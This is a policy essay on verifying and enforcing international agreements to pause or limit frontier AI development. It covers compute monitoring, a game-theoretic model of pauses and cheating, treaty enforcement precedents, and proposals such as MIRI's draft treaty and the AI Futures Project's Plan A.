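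The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) concludes that arms control's method of counting and capping weapons does not suit AI, a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. That is a good objection to counting AI systems, but the methods above count chips, which are easier to find. Baker (2023) argues more hopefully in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that early preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before.

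Monitoring for forbidden AI models would have to run during training, with a quick way to demand an explanation. If inspectors discover a forbidden model after training ends, its owner may already have copied it to places they will never find. Daley writes that a check this late "provides information, not a warning". By contrast, inspectors with access can weigh a country's uranium months after a plant has enriched it.

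### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman showed that governments allow only as much inspection as they think is compatible with their security. Daley argues that with AI, the amount they allow can shrink as monitoring improves.

Suppose American laboratories give Chinese inspectors only monthly totals of their computing. A good AI system might combine those totals with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model, or how quickly the United States could turn its data centres to military work. Beijing could also keep the data and analyse it again years later with better tools. Washington foresees this and hands over less. Beijing is then less sure that Washington is complying and asks for more, which alarms Washington further.

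Opponents of the agreement can also use the remaining doubt. During the debates over a nuclear test ban, scientists knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, and on whether the country could dig the cavity unnoticed. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be. As with the argument over three inspections or seven, the evidence could not settle how much doubt a government should accept.

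Daley would slow this cycle by building systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information, and by letting the inspected country check what information leaves its territory. Experts trusted by both sides would test the equipment by trying to defeat it before negotiating positions became fixed, and would publish how much uncertainty remained. An international group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI. In August 2026, the Washington think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

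No country has yet monitored another's AI, so Daley's cycle remains a prediction. The cycle seems more likely with network taps, which produce detailed records, than with limits on cables, which produce very little to analyse. Daley also accepts that a well-designed zero-knowledge proof can bound what it reveals.

### When the same ability needs less computing power

A limit on compute is useful only while compute is a fair guide to what an AI system can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a three-month training run that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 3,300 in two years and 370 in four. The 370 chips would draw about half a megawatt, little enough to hide in an office building. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds,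 which involves no new training run to declare. Daley therefore treats training compute as a temporary warning sign that governments will have to replace.

Governments could keep lowering the compute threshold, but each cut would bring in more developers and smaller sites, and eventually universities. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in April 2025, and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Ordinary devices are not a concern yet, since the AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. The blog Astral Codex Ten predicts that rivals who distrust each other will no longer be able to make a deal once a dangerous model needs only a university department's hardware, because anyone could hide a few machines.

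*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting dangerous research as well as the size of training runs. Restricting research deals with the source of the problem, but researchers can develop ideas on small computers or in conversation, which satellites and power meters can't detect. Enforcement would depend heavily on informers, and governments might have to punish scientists for publishing their work.

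After the AI Futures Project released its plan, one reader called for penalties for spreading new training methods. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another reader asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's secret research and somebody found a far more efficient method. Both governments would then know the method, and each could use it without the other finding out.

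The AI Futures Project proposes slowing work on algorithms, publishing the research, and letting AI improve mainly through additional chips. A hidden project could copy the published methods but not the chips, so it would fall further behind as the monitored data centres grew. The drawback is that the world would have much more computing power, which governments could quickly use in an AI race if the agreement collapsed.

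Governments could instead restrict the supply of chips and let research continue. One supporter of this approach guesses it could gain 15 to 30 years. It would also slow research, because researchers need chips for experiments, though people disagree about how much progress depends on chips. Ordinary users would have less AI and pay more for it. Each hidden chip would also matter more, because 100,000 hidden chips are 0.05 per cent of a world stock of 200 million but 5 per cent of a stock of 2 million.

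## A one-sided pause and a verified joint pause compared in a model

A country that stops frontier development alone can wait only until a rival catches up. If both stop, the pause can last longer, but each has to watch the other for cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts both kinds of pause into one mathematical model so that they can be compared on the same assumptions.

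The model has a leader and a follower. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader completes this period in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. Using powerful AI and training stronger AI both carry a risk of catastrophe, which safety research reduces. Many of the inputs come from the August 2026 proposals by AI Futures, including a 75 per cent chance that a full-speed takeoff ends in disaster. AI Futures offered that figure as an example and said it was highly uncertain.

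### How long one country can pause

AI Futures estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because China learns so much from American models and research.

In a simple version of Gan's model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month. Learning from the leader closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*₀ when the leader halts, then *u* = δ*G*₀/*a* is the ratio of learning to own research at that moment, and the follower catches up after

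*T*\* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + *u*)

For example, if the gap is 100 points, δ is 13.2 per cent and *a* is 3.4 points, then *u* is 3.9. Before the halt the follower gains 13.2 + 3.4, or 16.6 points a month, which puts it six months behind. After the halt it gains less each month because it has less left to learn. Six months into the halt it is still 31 points behind and gaining only 7.5 a month, so it needs another six months to catch up. The formula gives the same total of about 12 months, which is ln(4.9)/0.132.

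The six-month lead and the twelve-month delay are both inputs to the model, so it does not show that the real delay would be a year. Gan infers from them that about 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader. That share would be 94 per cent if the lead were four months and 58 per cent if it were eight. Nobody has measured the share directly. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would close a six-month lead in six months.

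A leader could also slow down without halting. If it advances at a steady speed ν below *a*, the follower eventually overtakes it unless the leader finishes the takeoff first. In the example, the leader could drop from 16.6 points a month to 3.4 and never lose its lead. But after a year at that speed the gap would be only 20 points, so a full halt would then be safe for about four months instead of twelve.

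The timing of a slowdown also matters. AI Futures favours rules that slow development most towards the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous and also most helpful to safety researchers. It proposes, among other rules, a ceiling on each company's monthly risk. Gan finds that this ceiling would cut the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 per cent if it had no rival. With a follower racing, the ceiling would raise the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, because the follower would catch up just when both countries' systems are most dangerous. Under a cruder AI Futures proposal, developers would have to spend 70 per cent of their compute on customers and 25 per cent on safety, leaving 5 per cent for more capable AI, and the global risk would fall to 41 per cent.

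The leader can also try to make its lead last longer. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from it extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is closer to what chip controls do, extends it to 13.3 months. This gives some support for putting more effort into stopping theft and distillation, though Gan does not consider how difficult either change would be.

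### What each government gains from an agreement

Under a joint pause, both countries stop trying to make AI more capable but continue their safety research. Each would still do better by advancing secretly while the other waits, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Gan sets the value of survival at 1 for each country and the value of controlling what comes after at 4. The two countries split the value of control equally if both pause or both develop AI. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country develops AI, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. In a catastrophe, each country loses the value of both survival and control but still bears its costs.

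| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (*C*) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances while the other waits (*B*) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (*R*) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances (*S*) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A joint pause is therefore worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Of that, 0.9 comes from lower risk and the rest from money saved on development. A country that catches the other cheating gets 1.0 if it restarts its own programme and 0.6 if it continues to wait, so its threat to restart is believable.

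### How much monitoring is enough

Suppose that monitoring would expose a cheating country *m* times a month on average, and that the other country has a response window of *w* months in which to restore its position. The chance that the cheating goes undetected for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). A country that cheats gets 1.0 if it is caught within the window and 3.2 if it is not, so it gets 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) on average. Complying gets it 2.5, so cheating is no better than complying only if *mw* is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ, a measure of how tempting it is to cheat. Deterrence therefore requires *m* to be at least ξ/*w*. With a 12-month window, that is 0.383/12, or 0.032 findings a month.

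Each country will also pay no more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is *C* − *R*, or 1.5. Monitoring costs each country η × *m*, with η set at 27, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible because the minimum *m* required, 0.032, is below this maximum.

Monitoring that produces 0.032 findings a month is very modest. It would take 31 months on average to expose a cheat, who would have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. A country would still not gain on average by cheating, because success adds only 0.7 to its payoff from complying, while being caught lowers it by 1.5. A government that thought a rival's breakout would be ruinous would want the chance of successful cheating to be much lower. Cutting it to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would accept.

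The model also leaves out the risk that inspectors will learn military and commercial secrets, a danger that Coe and Vaynman consider central. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If the harm from lost secrets rose in proportion to monitoring and was three-quarters as large as the value of those resources, η would rise from 27 to just over 47, and no agreement could start.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

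During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding chips, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute and catches up faster, which gives the leader less time to respond.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
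| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The countries will pay for monitoring that produces at most 0.056 findings a month. That rate deters cheating only while the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months, and the window falls below that after 18.9 months. By month 24, enough monitoring would still deter cheating, but paying for it would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it gets from racing.

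An obvious remedy is to stop the growth in chips, because the follower's catch-up time would not shrink if its compute did not grow. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. Stopping growth seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's plan, under which monitored chips would multiply so that hidden projects fell further behind. But the plan assumes that a secret project would have only a small stock of hidden chips, while Gan lets the follower resume its normal research programme with all the growth in compute since the pause began. If inspectors can see nearly all chips, Gan's assumption is probably too pessimistic for secret cheating. It fits better if a government expels the inspectors and openly resumes research in its data centres.

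*AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, suggests limits modeled on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Governments would set them so that a rogue developer always needed two to three years to reach dangerous AI. Whenever that time shortened, they would lower the number of chips anyone could hold or delete the strongest models. The author aims for three years to be confident that the true figure is at least one. This might keep the breakout time long enough, but governments would have to keep giving up capabilities they already had.

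### What moves the deadline

Gan changes the inputs one at a time to see how long the agreement would last.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
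| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Cannot start |
| Equal countries, if a six-month lead is decisive | Cannot start |
| Equal countries, if only a twelve-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |

With cheaper monitoring, the model stops at month 31.8 because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. In a simulation, shared safety research cut the risk remaining under a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoffs raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6, and a window of 5.4 months is then enough for the countries. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

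Closely matched countries have less time to respond to cheating because a follower with plenty of compute relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. If the two are exactly equal, whichever one cheats is ahead from the first day, so an agreement can work only if a short lead does no lasting harm. Equality may still make both sides more willing to sign an AI agreement, as rough equality helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit missiles, but a little cheating mattered less with missiles.

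The main example also favours an agreement more than it appears to. In it, the leader has a clear advantage in capability but gets only half the control if both countries race, though a country with a head start would probably expect more. If the leader's share is larger, the follower has less to gain from a joint pause and more reason to cheat. When the leader's share is 60 per cent, the agreement lasts less than three months.

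### How much each pause reduces the danger

The chances of catastrophe in the next table come from simulating the takeoff and are separate from the 10, 20 and 40 per cent in the payoffs. The last column shows what happens if the follower's programme continues to the end of its own takeoff after the leader finishes. A dash means Gan gives no figure.

| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Follower's programme runs to completion |
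|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | – |

Over the same 12 months, a joint pause is barely safer than a one-sided one, because most of the danger in this version of the model comes from the leader's own AI, and the leader does a year of safety research either way. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can continue after month 12, when a leader pausing alone would be overtaken. But these figures assume that both countries comply throughout. In the main example, the agreement holds for only 18.9 months, so the risk would be between 7 and 27 per cent.

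The first column also depends on the assumption that whichever country finishes first can make the other's AI harmless, perhaps through what Gan calls "a defensive intervention". A country able to do that would have the power its rival fears. Without that assumption, a one-sided pause achieves very little, and even two years of joint restraint leave a 79 per cent risk, because Gan assumes the follower learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate. If the follower learned at the full rate, the risk after a one-sided pause would be 62 per cent instead of 94. If it learned at half the rate but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 per cent. A leader with its own cautious programme would still have good reason to share its safety methods with the follower.

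A slower takeoff makes pauses less effective. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the remaining risk is 49 per cent with the best one-sided pause and 10 per cent with a 36-month joint pause. The date at which the agreement fails hardly changes.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

Gan says the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring, were chosen without evidence. The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that each government decides only once, with no chance to renegotiate.

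The payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but in the simulation the chance is 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a leader that restarted after catching a cheat would regain control worth 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, but spend an extra 0.6 on development, so it would rather keep waiting. The follower knows this, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating at first. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable and the threat to restart more believable. With the simulated risks, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, a joint pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

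A follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but if the leader restarted on schedule after 36 months, it would still finish the takeoff first, in month 39.6. Cheating would therefore help the follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it before either country finished. The risk figures, however, depend on who finishes first. If governments care only about that, a follower in this scenario has little reason to cheat, and the 18.9-month figure is too pessimistic.

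### Do other models agree?

Root's RAND model also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but here the two countries can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, yet both choose sabotage. Root then added "wonder weapons" that advanced AI might make possible, repeated rounds of play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition made the competition worse, but shared dangers made cooperation more likely.

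Gan's numbers support that last result. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent whatever the countries do, the gain from a joint pause falls from 1.5 to 0.6, and cheating becomes more tempting. Deterrence then requires 0.092 findings a month, but the countries would pay for only 0.022. They therefore cannot reach an agreement unless they share a danger that racing makes worse.

Gan suggests that renewing an agreement repeatedly could make it easier to sustain, as much of the theory of repeated games would predict, while Root found that repeated play increased the incentive to compete. Gan's model leaves out sabotage and attack, so a country that discovers cheating can only restart its programme or keep waiting. Adding the option of sabotage might deter some cheating, but it would also make governments more reluctant to show inspectors their data centres.

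*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), an earlier RAND paper, models when the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. It compares the shared harm from speeding up with the extra chance of winning multiplied by the value of being first. Suppose speeding up raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, and first place is worth 10 more than second. If the shared harm is below 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Above 3, mutual restraint is stable if each country believes the other will hold back. Gan's payoffs contain a similar threshold. A government that put the chance of catastrophe from its own secret breakout above 34 per cent would not cheat even if it were sure of escaping detection. Monitoring would then be needed more for reassurance than for deterrence.

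Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise find that a joint halt can serve each country's interest if governments fear loss of control enough, and that countries close in capability are the most tempted to race. In some cases, it makes sense for the leader to pause while the follower continues. They argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters and opinion polls, but these are weak evidence of what governments believe. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

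*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In that model, one country's decision to wait does not reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, so the country has no reason to hold back even if the catastrophe would be much worse. The main disagreement is over whether a country reduces the danger by waiting alone. In Gan's simulations, the size of the reduction depends on whether the leader can neutralise the follower's AI after finishing first. A one-sided pause cuts the risk from 80 to 29 per cent if it can, but only from 99 to 94 per cent if it cannot.

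## Enforcing an agreement and dealing with countries that stay out

Members of real treaties have had more ways to respond to cheating than Gan's model allows, including trade bans and complaints to the UN Security Council. Some treaties put pressure on countries that never joined. These regimes combine agreement with coercion, since they set out what everyone must do and threaten penalties that make it riskier to refuse.

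### The Security Council and North Korea

The nuclear regime divides enforcement between two bodies. IAEA inspectors report to the agency's board of 35 governments, which can find by majority vote that a country has broken its inspection agreement and refer the case to the UN Security Council. On its own, the board can do little more than withdraw technical help. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either.

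North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first let inspectors check its declarations in 1992. Their samples suggested it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Early in 1993 it refused to show them two waste sites and gave the three months' notice required to leave the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which only asked North Korea to reconsider; China could veto sanctions there. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

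That freeze lasted eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it left the treaty with a day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The board referred North Korea to the Council again that February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. Later sanctions banned most of its exports, yet by 2017 it had tested six bombs. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but this has not stopped the programme.

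The inspectors found the discrepancy within months, so the failure came afterwards. A delay of more than three years between a referral and a penalty would be far too long for AI. The United States and China could also use their Security Council vetoes to block penalties against themselves. The 2015 agreement with Iran avoided the veto through its snapback clause, but Iran had no veto, whereas a similar clause for AI would require the United States and China to give up theirs.

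### Trade limits on non-members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could have profited by making those chemicals for everyone else. The protocol therefore barred members from importing them from non-members starting in 1990, and from exporting them to non-members starting in 1993. It also provided for bans on products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were keeping to the limits were exempt.

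The Montreal Protocol also gave poorer members longer deadlines, and from 1991 a fund paid their extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member now belongs to the protocol, and members have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

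It also helped that no country had to go first, because the protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. But Montreal was an easier case than AI. Companies could make substitutes at a reasonable price, and DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support limits. A country that gives up frontier AI has no equivalent substitute to buy.

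The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with non-members. It bans members from selling them the most dangerous chemicals and, since 2000, a longer list that includes some with commercial uses. American chemical companies estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. They lobbied for the treaty, and the Senate approved it in April 1997, five days before it took effect. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out, mainly for military reasons. Trade limits can persuade a government whose companies want to export, but they have much less effect on one that thinks it needs the weapon.

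### How large a tariff would have to be

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus published a model of a "climate club", whose members charge an agreed minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to deter countries from staying out while benefiting from members' emissions cuts.

The model divides the world into 15 regions. With no tariff, no club holds together. At a carbon price of $50 a ton, a 5 per cent tariff brings in enough regions to achieve over 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100 a ton, participation stays low even with a 10 per cent tariff. These results assume that non-members do not retaliate.

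Stricter limits are harder to enforce with tariffs. Suppose that joining costs a country *c* per cent of its income each year, after subtracting its own benefit from the limit, and that each percentage point of tariff costs a non-member *e* per cent of its income. The country joins if the tariff is above *c*/*e*. If *e* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.3, a tariff of just over 3 per cent is enough. If giving up frontier AI would cost 5 per cent of income, the tariff would have to exceed 50 per cent, which would stop much of the trade that makes the tariff effective. It would take an even larger penalty to persuade a government that hoped to dominate the world with AI.

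Cutting off a country's supply of chips is more promising than a tariff, but it gives that country a strong reason to make its own, as the export controls on China do.

### Libya and the value of a promise

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Two months earlier, Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to the country. Libya let American and British experts take away its nuclear equipment and weapon designs. In return the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

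In February 2011 Libyans rose against their ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the air campaign that followed helped the rebels win. They killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said that the 2003 bargain was a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it.

The disarmament deal may not have made much difference to Gaddafi's fate. Libya had got very little of its nuclear equipment working and might not have had a bomb by 2011 anyway, and nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from an uprising. But a leader deciding whether to disarm will care less about exactly what Gaddafi was promised than about his overthrow eight years later. Libya had also kept some chemical weapons, which the new government disclosed, so neither side could fully rely on the other.

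AI agreements raise the same problem when they require a country to hand over chips or factories. The country gives up something that takes years to rebuild, in exchange for a promise that another country's next government may not keep.

### A treaty that permits force

Three proposals apply these tools to AI. The table gives their main differences.

| | Draft treaty from MIRI | Coalition of middle powers | Plan A |
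|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that there is a breach | A council, though a member may act first | The coalition's members | Each government for itself |
| Strongest penalty | Military attack on AI facilities | Complete economic isolation | Destruction of the rival's newer data centres |
| Computing power left after a collapse | Existing chips, plus those made since under monitoring | Whatever the holdouts have built | Far more than at the start, unless rivals destroy it |

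In a March 2023 article for Time magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He said governments should be prepared to bomb a data centre that violated the halt, even in a country outside the agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* grew out of that article and puts much of it into legal language. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

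The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Each country would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such groups working together could do it in 18 days, so the draft also forbids linking them.

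Members could not sell AI chips to non-members without special permission. A council of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected countries would make most decisions by majority vote, and no country would have a veto. If the council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes.

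However, a member could attack as a last resort, without waiting for the council, if it had "credible evidence" that anyone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The council would review the attack afterwards. The attacker would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and then stop if that happened, which is a sensible form of assurance. The other members, apparently including the target, would promise not to retaliate, but that promise is much harder to believe from a country with nuclear weapons.

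In practice, the United States and China would judge each other. The longer report by Scher and colleagues for MIRI proposes a council that starts with only those two countries, so neither could outvote the other. The draft also calls these attacks self-defence under the UN Charter. But under international law, a treaty cannot take rights away from a state that has not signed it, and the Charter overrides any conflicting treaty.

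In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government would have no reason to build superintelligence if it understood that doing so would kill everyone. A government that thought it had a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try, but it would face a coalition of powers that considered their own survival at stake. They cite the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

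That answer is reasonable for a small holdout but weak if the sceptical government is that of the United States or China, since no coalition could safely bomb either country. Among the great powers, the treaty would depend almost entirely on a shared belief in the danger.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or destroy its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines, and it could still be attacked afterwards. These terms make sense if any new superintelligence project would be fatal, but a country would give up its means of competing whether it stayed or left. A great power that had decided to leave would probably ignore them.

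Scher and colleagues concede that allowing chips to exist could let a country break out of an agreement too quickly. If countries scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to allow chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and political will could stop a cheating country in time.

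### Starting without the superpowers

The coalition proposal is for middle powers, countries that cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop one alone. They would form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China, and use trade to press both to accept inspections like those in MIRI's draft. Without a coalition, they could only ally with a superpower and hope that it respected their independence after it won.

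Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition, and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous development, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation.

Some middle powers have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Japan supplies essential chipmaking materials. Members would not need the Security Council's permission to stop selling either. It would be harder to judge whether a country outside the coalition had breached the limits, because it would not have let inspectors in. Members would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies, and many of them get much of their intelligence from the United States.

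The early penalties, such as limits on machine sales, are more credible than the final one, a full trade cutoff. The Dutch government might limit machine sales to an American factory if several other countries did the same, but it is hard to imagine Japan or Germany cutting off all trade with a country that defends them and buys a large share of their exports. The United States could also threaten to retaliate against the smallest members first. Nordhaus's club works because being shut out of a large market is expensive, and this coalition would have to begin with a fairly small market. A rule like Montreal's could help by delaying the penalties until enough chip suppliers and large economies had signed.

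If the coalition fell apart, its members would have lost some trade but would not have sped up a race. They might have made the race harder to influence, though, because a superpower under embargo would have built its own supply of whatever it lacked.

### Making each side's data centres vulnerable

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, inspections would cover nearly all AI chips. To penalise violations, the United States and China would each be able to destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo explains this "mutually assured compute destruction" in a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

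Kokotajlo would enforce an agreement between the United States and China in two ways. First, new American chips would need a regular code from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Second, each country would build its new data centres near the other, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, China could seize the sites in Mongolia, and the Americans there would presumably wreck their chips to keep them out of Chinese hands. Seizing the sites would be less likely to start a world war than a missile attack on Virginia.

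The aim is to make the plan's enormous growth in chips reversible. If governments went back to racing, destroying the new data centres would return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* works out what would happen if nobody destroyed them. The plan's figures imply that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI research about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. A cheat could also use algorithms that developers had published but governments had banned.

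That would make the threat of destruction essential, and Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors might need days to notice a breach, and by then the cheating country might have disabled the codes and sent troops to guard its data centres. Above all, the other side might decide not to act, because the fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from firing first could also keep it from punishing a breach under Plan A.

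If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres in response, China would lose its own too. Each country would still have a reserve of older chips, which the deal leaves out of reach. By Forethought's reading of the plan, China's computing power in 2040 would be more than half of America's before the destruction but only a tenth of America's afterwards. China would wreck its economy and enter the new race further behind. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy American robots and chip factories, and lose its own.

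The threat also weakens over time. A government will destroy the data centres only if it expects to lose more from the rival's breakout than from the destruction. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, because AI does most of the work. By then, destroying the data centres would ruin both economies, and a breakout would also be much faster.

Kokotajlo accepts that the destruction would be enormously expensive but considers this an advantage, because no government would resort to it in a dispute over tariffs. A government would still do it to stop something it feared more than the expense. If a government were not that frightened, Kokotajlo argues, the danger would probably be smaller, and the world would at least have gained several years to prepare. The first part of this reply is persuasive. But a government's fear depends on what it understands, and Kokotajlo's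 own greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

Forethought proposes that governments ban new data centres at first and let AI improve through better software, because they could easily allow more chips later, whereas nobody would want to scrap trillions of dollars' worth of chips already built. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but replies that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that plentiful chips would let developers use safer, less efficient designs. Both routes are therefore hard to reverse, but freezing hardware seems the better first step if governments doubt they would ever destroy existing chips, and they probably should doubt it.

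Forethought also suggests overcoming hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a breach. This would make the threat more credible, but a single false alarm could destroy two economies. Friedman thinks vulnerable data centres could tempt governments to strike first even if people control the strikes.

The draft treaty has a milder form of the same problem. It lets monitored factories keep making chips, so if the treaty collapsed, there would be more computing power than when it began. But it also bans research into better algorithms and chips, so a country that cheated would have fewer new methods ready to use.

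### Who settles a disagreement under Plan A

The blogger 1a3orn told the AI Futures Project that its plan was incomplete because it covered in detail how countries would inspect and destroy data centres, but included almost nothing on how they would settle a dispute before reaching that point. In one episode of the project's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want a ban and Chinese ones do not, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban on condition that the United States adopts one too.

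1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts have to judge whether a research project is dangerous, and they disagree. A country might also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, perhaps because its economy depended less on AI than its rival's. Leaders who foresaw this would hesitate to sign an agreement.

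A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. The member argued that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present race even without formal procedures. The project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* later called the criticisms from 1a3orn and from Tom Davidson of Forethought constructive.

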